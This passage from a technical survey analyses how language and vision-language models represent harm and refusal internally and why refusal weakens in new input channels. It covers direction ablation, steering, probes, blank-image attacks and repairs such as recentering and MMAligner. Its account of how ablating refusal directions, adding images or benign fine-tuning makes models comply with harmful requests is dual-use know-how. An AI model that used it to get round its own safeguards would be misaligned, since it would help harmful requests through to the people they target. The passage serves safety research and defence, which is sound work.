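The result of removal also depends on where the boundary is. In the two-number example, position 0 is below the boundary of 0.5, so removal makes the model answer everything. If the boundary were at −1, removal would make it refuse everything. Removal can also damage the model's writing, and a garbled reply could be miscounted as a success because it contains no refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) therefore count a removal as successful only if the reply is still coherent. In Qwen2.5-3B, replies began to lose coherence when they removed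 three or more directions at once.

Adding a direction is an even less specific test. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. They tested Gemma 2 9B on 100 prompts that called for refusal and 100 benign ones, chosen so that the model initially refused half of each. Adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals to at least 92% in both groups. This included the direction for incomplete questions, so a direction can pass this test without representing harm.

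### Harm and refusal have different directions

Safety-trained models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the difference in mean activations between the two sets mixes the model's recognition of harm with its upcoming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using the model's mistakes, where it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

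Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. A few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn separate the two. The model can attend to the full instruction from both positions. At each position, they located a cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and a cluster of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to, both the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

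At the end of the instruction, activations for requests that the model wrongly answered or refused tended to lie near those for other requests of the same harmfulness. For example, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests at this position, but closer to harmless requests that it answered at the end of the prompt. This suggests that the activation mainly reflects harm at the end of the instruction and the coming decision at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

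Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the clusters. Both positions may represent harm, with the second wrong more often because the model misjudges some requests between the two. Adding each direction doesn't show which explanation is right, because both directions make the model refuse harmless requests. Pushing the model toward "harmful" at the second step can lead to refusal through the third and fourth steps.

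They therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. In this task the two directions have different effects:

| Request | Normal answer | After a change in the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the refusal direction kept the answers at "No" or moved them there. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have pushed them toward "Certainly", so this is good evidence that the two directions play different roles.

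The evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged is weaker, because the direction may simply make the word "No" more likely. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction may act shallowly, by eliciting words of refusal. So the refusal direction seems to belong near the fourth step, while the harm direction belongs to the second.

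A model can therefore still recognize harm after a change in the input stops it from refusing. Zhao and colleagues tested this with harmful requests whose persuasive wording had led Qwen2 to comply. A classifier based on the model's own harm activations still identified 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text. The 25% that the classifier missed show that the model doesn't always recognize harm, even in text. The test used only text prompts, so it doesn't show whether the model recognizes harm equally well in images or speech.

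The harm direction is also an average over different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that it varied between risk categories, while the refusal direction was more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* likewise found that the directions for different kinds of harm never merged into one during Olmo 3 7B's training. A direction computed from weapons requests may therefore be a poor measure of harm in a channel where most harmful requests are about fraud.

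### One dimension or several

Several results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a single direction may not carry all refusals. If one did, predicting refusal would require only each prompt's position along that direction and the position of the boundary.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with weights of zero or more. For example, if b₁ and b₂ are basic directions, then b₁ + b₂ and 3b₁ + b₂ also raise refusal when added and lower it when removed. The basic directions are at right angles to each other, so they are not slight variations on one direction.

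Two directions at right angles can still affect each other because a model's layers are not linear. Removing one direction in an early layer can change the activation's position along the other in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected. They still found several independent refusal directions under this stricter criterion.

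Joad and colleagues found that their 11 directions typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, which corresponds to angles of 53 to 66 degrees. They then removed each direction in turn, and also removed a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of rightly refused prompts that each model stopped refusing:

| Model | Weakest single-kind direction | Strongest single-kind direction | Mixed direction |
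|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 14.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9 | 73.5 | 87.1 |

The mixed direction alone accounts for most refusals in all three models, so the different kinds of refusal must have a lot in common, even though a direction computed from only one kind usually captures little of what they share. Noise may partly explain why the single-kind directions are weak, since Joad and colleagues estimated each from only 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones.

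Wang and colleagues compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless requests where the model had been instructed to refuse everything. For harmful requests, a single direction was enough to produce or suppress refusal in both models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and adding more directions helped little. Even five directions didn't reliably control the instructed refusals. Removing the directions for harmful-request refusals also had little effect on instructed refusals.

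One dimension is therefore a reasonable approximation for refusals caused by harmful requests, at least in models of this size. The approximation can fail for a new kind of input if the model starts refusing for other reasons. For example, a speech model may decline because it can't process the recording. A count of refusals would include that reply, even though the harm direction may not have contributed to it.

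### Decodable information and information in use

Many studies of activations train a probe without intervening on the model. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the prompt from the activation. If it succeeds on new prompts, the property is decodable, but the model may not use it. In the earlier example with a harm score and a channel marker, a probe could predict the channel perfectly although the marker had no effect on refusal.

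Real models can also hold decodable information about harm without acting on it. Zhao and colleagues examined models that had been further trained to accept harmful requests, and found that this training had barely changed the models' internal representation of harm. A probe would still detect from such a model's internal state that a request is harmful, but the model no longer refuses it. The failure therefore occurs after the first two steps, which are intact.

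Whether a model uses information also depends on the task. The harm direction affects the model's answer when it is asked whether a request is dangerous, but the same information may have little effect on whether it refuses that request. Tests in which a model correctly labels harmful images therefore can't replace tests in which it receives those images as requests.

Models that refuse equally often can still differ in what can be decoded from their activations. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of small Qwen1.5 models that had received the same safety training. One model in each pair had first been trained on harmful examples. Both models in each pair almost never complied with the harmful requests in a standard test. Yang and colleagues then converted the models' intermediate activations into lists of 20 likely words and counted the words that named harmful goals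 or the means to achieve them. The models first trained on harmful examples had slightly more of these words, with an average of 0.106 more per list at the 4-billion-parameter size.

That difference was small and didn't affect refusals in the test. But when both kinds of model received the same further training on harmful examples, compliance at first rose faster in those with the harmful history. Two models with the same refusal rate may therefore respond differently to later changes.

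Probes can overfit just as channel classifiers can. One check is to train a second probe on shuffled labels. The original probe is informative only to the extent that it outperforms the second. Even then, only an intervention can test whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In speech models, probes and interventions can give very different results.

### Safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge

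*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used probes to compare two reasons for refusing. A model may decline to give a private person's phone number because that would violate their privacy, or a fictional character's because no such number exists.

Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one refusal prompt of each kind and, for each, a control that the model should answer. For phone numbers, the controls might ask for the number of the Library of Congress or of a building's management office. The similar wording made it harder for a probe to succeed by detecting a topic or style. They kept only sets in which all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, three as released and three with additional refusal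 training.

The directions from control to refusal were similar for safety and knowledge refusals, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. Even so, a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. The same asymmetry appeared in two newer models, on a second dataset, and after Son and colleagues reversed the order of the additional training.

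The error rates for the released version of Llama 3 show how little a probe's performance on its own kind of refusal says about transfer:

| Probe trained on | Error on the same kind | Error on the other kind | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 0.18 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Knowledge refusals | 0.05 | 0.41 | +0.36 |

This pattern could arise if activations have two features, one that rises slightly before any refusal and another that rises strongly when a question concerns something that doesn't exist. A probe trained on safety refusals could use only the first feature, which also works for knowledge refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals would rely mainly on the second, stronger feature, which is absent from safety refusals. Son and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the knowledge probe depends on features specific to knowledge refusals.

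The domain adaptation bound can't capture this asymmetry. Swapping source and target changes neither the divergence, which is defined as an absolute difference, nor λ, which is a sum of the two errors. Only the source error differs between the two directions, and for Llama 3 it makes the bound 0.13 lower for the knowledge probe, which transfers badly, than for the safety probe, which transfers well. The bound may still hold in both cases, but it ranks the probes in the wrong order.

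Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy does better in principle because it keeps the sign of the difference. The last column of the table shows this discrepancy when each probe is compared with the true labels, which requires target labels.

Son and colleagues' result is about probes, not the models' own refusals, since all six models refused every refusal prompt in the final set. The prompts were all typed text, so the experiment doesn't show that transfer between input channels is asymmetric. But it gives a reason to measure transfer in each direction separately, because a probe trained on text may fail on images even if one trained on images works on text.

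## Kinds of shift and the refusal failures each predicts

A model that refuses typed requests for help with a crime may answer the same requests in another channel because it fails to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Sometimes only the mix of requests has changed, and the model responds to each kind of request as before. Domain adaptation theory classifies these changes as different kinds of shift. The kind of shift determines what data we need to predict refusals and which fixes can work.

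### Shifts in the inputs

Let x be an input and y its right label, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Their joint probability factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines the simple kinds of shift according to which factor differs between source and target.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. If a chat service becomes popular with chemistry students, it gets more questions about solvents, but each question is as harmful or harmless as before. Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. For example, a larger share of requests may be harmful, while the harmful ones look the same as before. Under conditional shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different chance of being harmful. This happens if a developer rewrites its policy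 to forbid a topic it used to allow. Kouw and Loog call this concept shift and require P(x) to stay fixed, although in practice both often change.

They also point out that a developer can correct for label shift or covariate shift without labeled examples from both domains, but can't adapt to concept shift without labeled target data.

The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which multiplies each source example's loss by

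w(x) = P(x) in the target / P(x) in the source

This works only if the source covers the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) calls this condition sufficient support, meaning that the source density is at least some ε > 0 wherever target inputs occur.

In high dimensions, weighting becomes useless long before support is missing in this strict sense. Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and a new channel shifts each by 0.1. The weights are then so uneven that about 6 × 10¹⁷ source prompts have an effective sample size of one target prompt, by the usual measure.

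Different input channels share no inputs, so their supports don't overlap at all. That rules out weighting the inputs, but transfer can still succeed. Johansson and colleagues cite classifiers trained only on plain handwritten digits that got more than 55% right on digits laid over color photographs, where guessing would give 10%. A network can do this if it gives both kinds of image similar activations. The shift in activations therefore matters more for refusal than the shift in raw inputs.

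### From inputs to activations

Changing a request's channel by translating it, encoding it or reading it aloud doesn't change its correct label. The change is therefore a covariate shift in the inputs with missing support, perhaps combined with label shift if people use the channels for different purposes. Covariate shift guarantees little by itself, since it is assumed in five of the seven results on the hardness of domain adaptation that Redko and colleagues list.

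The later layers of a model also don't receive the request itself. They receive an activation z = φ(x), where φ stands for everything that the earlier layers do. Johansson and colleagues show what this does to the chance of harm:

P(y | z) in the target = average of P(y | x) over all inputs x with φ(x) = z, weighted by how often each x occurs in the target

The source version has the same form but uses source frequencies. The two versions agree for every possible source and target only if φ is invertible, meaning that no two inputs share an activation. If φ maps harmful and benign inputs to the same activation, their proportions there can differ between channels. When they do, the activations show conditional shift even though the inputs show only covariate shift.

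One of their examples applies easily to refusal. Suppose that requests vary in harm and bluntness. In the typed training data, every harmful request is blunt and every benign one is polite, and the new channel reverses this. The right label depends only on harm in both channels. Suppose also that the activation preserves only bluntness. A model that refuses blunt requests then makes no mistakes on typed text but gets every request in the new channel wrong. The activations have the same distribution in both channels, so their divergence is zero. An activation that preserved only harm would look just as good as this one on labeled text and unlabeled data from the new channel, but a model that used it would make no mistakes in either channel.

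The layers can also discard information about which channel an input came from. Aligning the points in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample did this, so the same position had opposite labels in the two channels. An activation can therefore be fully informative about harm within each channel and still show conditional shift between them.

Two different prompts rarely produce exactly the same 4,096 numbers, so φ may seem nearly invertible in practice. But if each activation occurs in only one channel, the activations have missing support instead. Experiments on refusal also suggest that the decision depends mostly on a few directions, and a prompt's position along one direction captures almost nothing else about the prompt.

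*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) gives conditions under which the reverse inference is valid. If a representation keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the label in both domains, and a given value of the representation implies the same label probabilities in both, then the full inputs show only covariate shift.

Theorems that assume covariate shift therefore don't automatically apply to activations, even when the assumption is true of the inputs. For example, importance weighting could give a large weight to a source prompt whose activation has a different meaning in the target. Ben-David and colleagues' bound still holds because conditional shift raises λ, the term that requires target labels. Johansson and colleagues' bound has a separate term, which they describe as unobservable, for the information that φ loses.

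One term in Bouvier and colleagues' bound measures how much the relationship between activations and labels differs between the two channels. Another measures the lowest error anyone could achieve when predicting the target labels from the target activations. If an activation's meaning changes but it still contains the information about harm, only the first term has to grow. If that information is gone, the second term grows, and no new way of reading the activations will help.

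### Three causes of the same refusal rate

Suppose a model computes a harm score for each request and refuses if the score exceeds a boundary of 1.5. On typed text, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 3 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones. Three different changes in a new channel each reduce refusals of harmful requests from 93% to 31%:

| Case | Harmful mean | Benign mean | Boundary | Harmful refused | Benign refused | AUROC |
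|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% | 0.98 |
| (a) Offset | 1 | −2 | 1.5 | 31% | 0.02% | 0.98 |
| (b) Lost separation | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.76 |
| (c) Raised boundary | 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 31% | 0.02% | 0.98 |

Each refusal rate is Φ(mean − boundary), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For harmful requests this gives Φ(1.5) = 0.93 on typed text and Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 in the other three cases. The AUROC is Φ((difference between the means) / √2).

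Each case has an approximate counterpart in a real channel. For images, *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found an offset toward the side that the model treats as safe, along with some loss of separation. For language, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that harmful and benign requests were poorly separated in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba. For tools, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found that harm stayed decodable but models refused only at a higher harm score.

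A test that sends only harmful requests can't distinguish the three cases. Adding benign requests identifies lost separation, because d′ falls from 3 to 1 there and stays at 3 in the other two cases. The threshold measure c rises from 0 to 1 with lost separation and to 2 with an offset or a raised boundary. Fairly small samples are enough to identify lost separation. With 100 requests of each kind, a model with an offset will probably refuse no benign ones, and the standard correction for zero counts then gives a d′ of about 2.1 instead of 3, which is still well above the value for lost separation.

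Benign requests don't help distinguish an offset from a raised boundary. If a request scores s as typed text, the model refuses it when s − 2 > 1.5 under the offset and when s > 3.5 under the raised boundary. These conditions are equivalent, so the model makes the same decision on every request, and the two cases differ only in the model's internals.

The same ambiguity affects studies that measure only behavior. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. Average d′ varied less consistently. It was higher with prompts that stressed answering (2.46) than with those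 that stressed evidence (2.25) or clarification (2.28), but most other differences were not significant. Lost separation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect. But a system prompt could produce the change in c by lowering every harm score or by raising the boundary. The evidence is also limited for the three proprietary models, which received only 28 to 30 requests each.

### How the example fits the theory

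Half of the requests in this example are harmful. A score of 0.5 on typed text then implies a 5% chance of harm. The same score implies a 95% chance after the offset and a 50% chance when separation is lost. Both changes are conditional shifts in the score, even though the correct label of each request stays the same.

With a raised boundary, the chance remains 5%. The scores haven't shifted, but later layers respond to them differently. The bound can be badly wrong here if a developer applies it to the score alone. The source error is 0.07, the divergence is 0 and λ is 0.13, so the bound would be 0.20, while the model's true target error is 0.35. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the same function of the score makes the decisions in both channels. Here the later layers must also be using something else, such as the presence of a list of tools.

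Label shift looks different from all three cases. If only 5% of requests in the new channel are harmful and nothing else changes, the model still refuses 93% of harmful requests and 7% of benign ones. But its overall refusal rate falls from 50% to 11%, and the share of its refusals that are correct falls from 93% to 42%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate might wrongly conclude that refusal had failed to transfer.

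Label shift also changes how likely a request with a given score is to be harmful. At a score of 1.5, that chance falls from 50% to 5%. Researchers therefore need the same share of harmful requests in both channels to test for conditional shift, as defined in the three cases.

An offset affects the joint error λ differently than lost separation does. After the offset, the best boundary is 1.5 for typed text (the source) and −0.5 for the new channel (the target), and the best shared boundary is their midpoint, 0.5. On typed text, the shared boundary wrongly refuses 31% of benign requests and answers 0.6% of harmful ones, for an error of 0.157. In the new channel, it wrongly refuses 0.6% of benign requests and answers 31% of harmful ones, so the error is again 0.157 and λ is about 0.315. If each channel can have its own boundary, the error in each is 0.067, and λ falls to 0.13.

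When separation is lost, a channel-specific boundary helps much less, reducing λ only from 0.42 to 0.38. A large drop in λ when the classifier is given the channel as an input therefore suggests an offset. The drop won't improve the bound, though, because letting classifiers use the channel raises the divergence to its maximum.

### What recentering can and can't repair

One way to repair an offset is recentering, which shifts all target scores so that their average matches the source average. In the example, the average is 1.5 on typed text and −0.5 after the offset, so recentering adds 2. It has different effects in the three cases:

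| Case | Amount added | Harmful refused afterward | Benign refused afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Offset | 2 | 93% | 7% |
| (b) Lost separation | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| (c) Raised boundary | 0 | 31% | 0.02% |

Recentering fully repairs the offset. When separation is lost, the model still gets 31% of each group wrong after recentering. The two groups overlap too much for any other boundary to bring both error rates below 31%, since a lower boundary makes the model refuse more benign requests and a higher one makes it answer more harmful ones. When the boundary is raised, recentering changes nothing because the average was already correct.

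Adding 2 to every score, without first measuring the averages, would restore the original refusal rates whether the problem was an offset or a raised boundary. So successful steering toward refusal doesn't show which one it was.

Recentering needs no harm labels, but it assumes that the share of harmful requests is the same in both channels. If there is an offset and only 5% of the target requests are harmful, the target average is −1.85, and recentering adds 3.35 instead of 2. The model then refuses 99.8% of harmful requests but also 44% of benign ones. A developer can avoid this by calculating the averages from matched sets, such as the same prompts in both channels, and then applying the correction to real traffic.

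### Diagnosing a real model

Researchers can't observe the harm score directly, but they can estimate it with a probe trained on source activations. Applying that probe to target activations without retraining tests whether harm can still be read in the same way. Training a second probe on labeled target activations tests whether they contain information about harm in any form that the probe can read.

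In the example, the offset lowers the frozen probe's accuracy from 93% to 65%, and retraining the probe restores it to 93%. When separation is lost, the frozen probe is 62% accurate, and retraining raises that to only 69%. When the boundary is raised, the frozen probe stays at 93%, but the model refuses far less.

Because real activations have many dimensions, the information about harm may also have moved to a different direction. In that case, the frozen probe does badly even at ranking requests, but a retrained probe does well. A low AUROC along the source direction therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone. If a retrained probe also does badly, loss is more likely, although a simple probe might miss information in a more complicated form. Zhang and colleagues' example of an encoding that Mistral-7B couldn't read is an extreme case of lost information.

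Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used frozen probes to study a change in a model's weights rather than its input channel. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data such as general instructions and math problems, producing 138 new versions. Of these, 84 complied with at least ten percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. They probed each version at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, where the model starts its reply.

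At the end of the request, the frozen probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. At the end of the prompt, harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless ones had not moved. Among the versions with weakened refusal, the probe kept a median of only 38% of its original d′ at that position, and with its original boundary it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. The AUROC still stayed at or above 0.981 because the two groups had started so far apart, so a new boundary would still have separated them.

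So the same model can appear to have a raised boundary at one position and partly lost separation at another. The diagnosis can also depend on the layer. If a new channel lowers harm scores at layer 20, measurements at layer 15 will show normal scores but too little refusal, which looks like a raised boundary. Measurements at layer 25 will show an offset. A diagnosis therefore needs to include the layer and position where it applies.

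As a control, Cao and colleagues also used a frozen probe for whether a request was longer than average. At the end of the prompt, this probe lost separation too, keeping a median of 72% where refusal had survived and 58% where it had weakened, so some of the change at that position had nothing to do with harm. But in each of the eight models, the harm probe ranked every version with weakened refusal below all the others, while the length probe did so in only two.

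Researchers can find out which change affects refusal by transplanting scores between channels. They run the model on a typed request but replace its harm score with the score from the same request in the new channel. If the shift is an offset, refusals of harmful typed requests should fall to 31%, because the transplanted scores are too low. If the shift is a raised boundary, refusals should stay at 93%, because the transplanted scores are normal and the new channel causes the failure through its effect on later layers. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports a related intervention that takes the average change an image makes to the activation and adds it to requests without an image.

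The table gives the expected signs of each change. When several changes occur together, each repair will fix only part of the problem.

| Change | Behavior | Activations | Test that identifies it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Both refusal rates stay the same; the overall rate changes | Each group's scores stay the same; the mix changes | Equal shares of harmful requests remove the difference | Usually none; adjust the boundary if the costs of mistakes justify it |
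| Covariate shift with enough support | Refusal rates change with the kinds of request | Each activation implies the same chance of harm but occurs more or less often | Reweighted source results match the target | More training examples of the requests that have become common |
| Missing support | Unpredictable from source data alone | Target activations lie where there are no source activations | Labeled target requests | Safety training with examples from the new channel |
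| Conditional shift: offset | c rises; d′ stays the same | Both groups move together; AUROC stays high | Recentering or transplanting typed-text scores restores refusal | Recentering or a channel-specific boundary |
| Conditional shift: lost separation | d′ falls | The groups overlap, and a retrained probe also does badly | No shift of the scores or the boundary restores both refusal rates | Training the model to understand the channel and recognize harm in it |
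| Raised boundary | c rises; d′ stays the same | Scores stay the same at the measured layer | Recentering does nothing; transplanted scores produce normal refusal on typed text | Safety training in the new channel, or steering toward refusal |

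## Refusal when the request comes with an image

A picture can take up far more of a model's input than the typed question beside it. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, a 1024-by-768-pixel picture became about 770 vectors in Qwen3-VL models and more than 3,300 in InternVL3.5. Attention can carry information from all of these vectors to the last position of the prompt, so even a picture unrelated to the request can change the activation there.

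### Activations with and without an image

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, found that adding even a blank image to a harmful question can make a model much more likely to give an unsafe reply. They tested three models that combine an image encoder with the text model Vicuna. They asked each question alone, with a harmless photo, with a noisy photo, with a blank image, and with a caption instead of the photo. When they reduced the models' activations to two dimensions, the versions with an image were clearly separated from those without one. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of the questions alone, 5.5% with a caption, 56.9% with a blank image and 61.5% with the original photo.

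The separation between the two groups doesn't explain the size of this effect. On a second set of prompts, written by people to get around refusals, activations with and without images were also separated, but a blank image raised the rate of unsafe replies only from 12.7% to 23.9%. As with the divergence in the error bound, we can't use a difference between two channels to predict how much refusal will weaken.

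Liu and colleagues then tried a form of recentering. They estimated how a meaningless image changes the activations and reversed that change while the model ran. On the first set, unsafe replies to the original image requests fell from 61.5% to 3.2%, while accuracy on a test of science questions fell by about two points. Both safety sets contain only harmful requests, so these figures don't show whether the model regained its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more often.

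Zou and colleagues asked whether images move activations in a direction related to safety. They made a text version of each image request by replacing the picture with a caption written by the model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a probe trained on the text versions to tell safe requests from unsafe ones was about 90% accurate on new text but only about 60% accurate on image requests. It labeled about 95% of the safe image requests and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe. Zou and colleagues call this "safety perception distortion".

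A new probe trained on labeled image requests was only about 65% accurate. If images had caused only an offset, it should have been about 90% accurate again, so harmful and harmless requests had also become harder to tell apart, at least for a linear probe.

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, write the safety-related part of the shift as

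shift toward "safe" = (activation with image − activation with text description) · s

where s is the unit vector from the average harmful text prompt to the average harmless one. They object that a caption can leave out details of the picture, in which case the subtraction compares two different requests. They instead reduce the weight of individual image vectors and measure how far this can move the activation back toward refusal. It moved farther for 100 harmful image requests than for 100 ordinary ones, although the two groups came from different benchmarks and so differed in more than harm.

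The direction of the shift is associated with whether the model refuses. Zou and colleagues found that the shift's cosine similarity with s was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. They sorted the requests by outcome first, so this result doesn't yet show that the direction can predict refusal.

Removing the component along s also changed behavior. Zou and colleagues tested this on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests in matching text and image versions. When the pictures contained both a scene and writing, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 70.5% of requests before the removal and 43.6% after it. It complied with 49.2% of the text versions. Not every kind of picture weakened refusal, since with generated scenes alone the model complied with 45.4% of requests before the removal, slightly less than for text.

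### Paired requests and the refusal boundary

*MMAligner*, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates where the refusal boundary lies. It uses 972 pairs from MM-SafetyBench, each containing the same harmful request as text alone and as text with an image. Four open models refused an average of 57.5% of the text versions and 25.9% of the image versions. Refusal rates were also lower with images for two closed models, falling from 83.0% to 57.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 69.0% to 46.9% for Gemini 3 Flash.

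The image versions might have been less clear about what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash compared the two versions of each harmful request and judged that 97% and 98% of the pairs had the same intent. This check is weaker than it looks because, according to the published instructions, the judges would receive only the text part of the image request, and without seeing the image they couldn't assess what it added. The second check, the sorting of replies described earlier, is better evidence that the models had usually understood the request.

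Zhang and colleagues then located the boundary in four steps:

1. They chose the layer where safe text prompts and refused harmful ones had the least similar activations. This was layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL and layer 30 of 40 in Llama 3.2 Vision.
2. They took the difference in means between the refused harmful text prompts and the safe ones, scaled to length 1, as the direction d.
3. They took 20 safe requests from one channel and added a multiple of d to each activation. For each request, a binary search found the smallest push that turned the answer into a refusal.
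4. They took the median of these pushes as the boundary τ for that channel.

Their method measures an image request's position from the average safe image request, so the request is inside the boundary when

(x − average safe image activation) · d > τ for images

The direction comes from text alone, but text and images each get their own τ.

A control experiment tested whether the direction of the push matters. Zhang and colleagues took 50 safe image requests per model and moved their activations by τ in one of three directions. The table gives the refusal rates:

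| Direction of the push | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along d | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| Opposite to d | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| At right angles to d | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is less informative than the other two. τ is defined as the median push that makes the model refuse a safe image request, so a push of that size should cause refusals in about half of such requests. The other two rows show that an equally large push in another direction has little effect. So the later layers still respond to the text-derived direction when the input includes an image. The experiment doesn't show that this direction represents harm, because adding a direction can cause refusal for other reasons.

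### The share inside the boundary as a predictor

If the boundary describes the model's decisions, the share of harmful requests inside it should match the share that the model refuses:

| Model | Text: inside | Text: refused | Image: inside | Image: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 31.89% | 41.56% | 0.00% | 0.62% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 31.79% | 30.35% | 0.01% | 4.01% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 91.56% | 82.00% | 42.59% | 49.79% |
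| Llama 3.2 Vision | 88.99% | 76.23% | 51.85% | 49.28% |

For requests with images, the predicted and actual refusal rates differ by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Assuming that each model refuses these requests as often as text requests would give an average error of 31.6 points. The method doesn't guarantee that the predicted and actual rates will agree, because it sets the boundary using only replies to safe requests.

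Still, this is a sample of only four models, and they fall into two pairs with similar results within each. In the stronger pair, the share of requests inside the boundary is nine percentage points higher for Llama than for Qwen, though their refusal rates are almost equal. Even when the share inside the boundary matches the refusal rate, the requests inside the boundary may not be the ones the model refused.

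The observed rates are uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues later tested the same four models, without any defense, on 772 of the 972 image requests. The refusal rate rose from 0.62% to 25.39% for LLaVA-1.5, from 4.01% to 29.15% for LLaVA-NeXT, and from 49.28% to 61.25% for Llama, but fell from 49.79% to 36.53% for Qwen2.5-VL. The smaller sample can't explain the rise for LLaVA-1.5, which refused only six of the 972 requests in the first test and 196 of the 772 in the second. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the differences. The average error of the boundary share is 3.6 points against the original rates and 17.5 points against the later ones.

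As a forecast, the method has the same limit as λ. It needs labeled image requests, and anyone who has those could count how many the model refuses. It does, however, give an indication of why refusal fails.

### Moving harmful image requests back inside

The repair, MMAligner, trains the model to put harmful image requests inside the boundary. Let δ be how far a request lies beyond τ, with negative values for requests that fall short. For harmful image requests, training minimizes a weighted sum of

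log(1 + e^(−δ)) and max(0, δ)²

The first term is large for requests outside the boundary and shrinks as they move inside. The second penalizes moving them much farther than necessary, because overshooting can damage the model's writing. Two more terms keep the activations of benign image requests close to where they were.

After training on 200 pairs, the models refused on average 99.8% of the 772 held-out harmful image requests. Their scores on two tests of general ability, MMBench and MMStar, fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%, and no model refused more than 3.3% of a set of benign image requests. On SaLAD, a benchmark of dangerous everyday situations, refusal rose from 23.8% to only 75.0%, so the correction learned from one dataset transferred only partly to another.

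The 99.8% also depends on a broad definition of refusal. Under the judge's instructions, a reply that merely describes the picture counts as a refusal. In a published example about hidden cameras, the trained LLaVA-NeXT describes a camera on a wall without declining the request. That reply is safe, but it isn't evidence that the model's original refusal behavior has returned.

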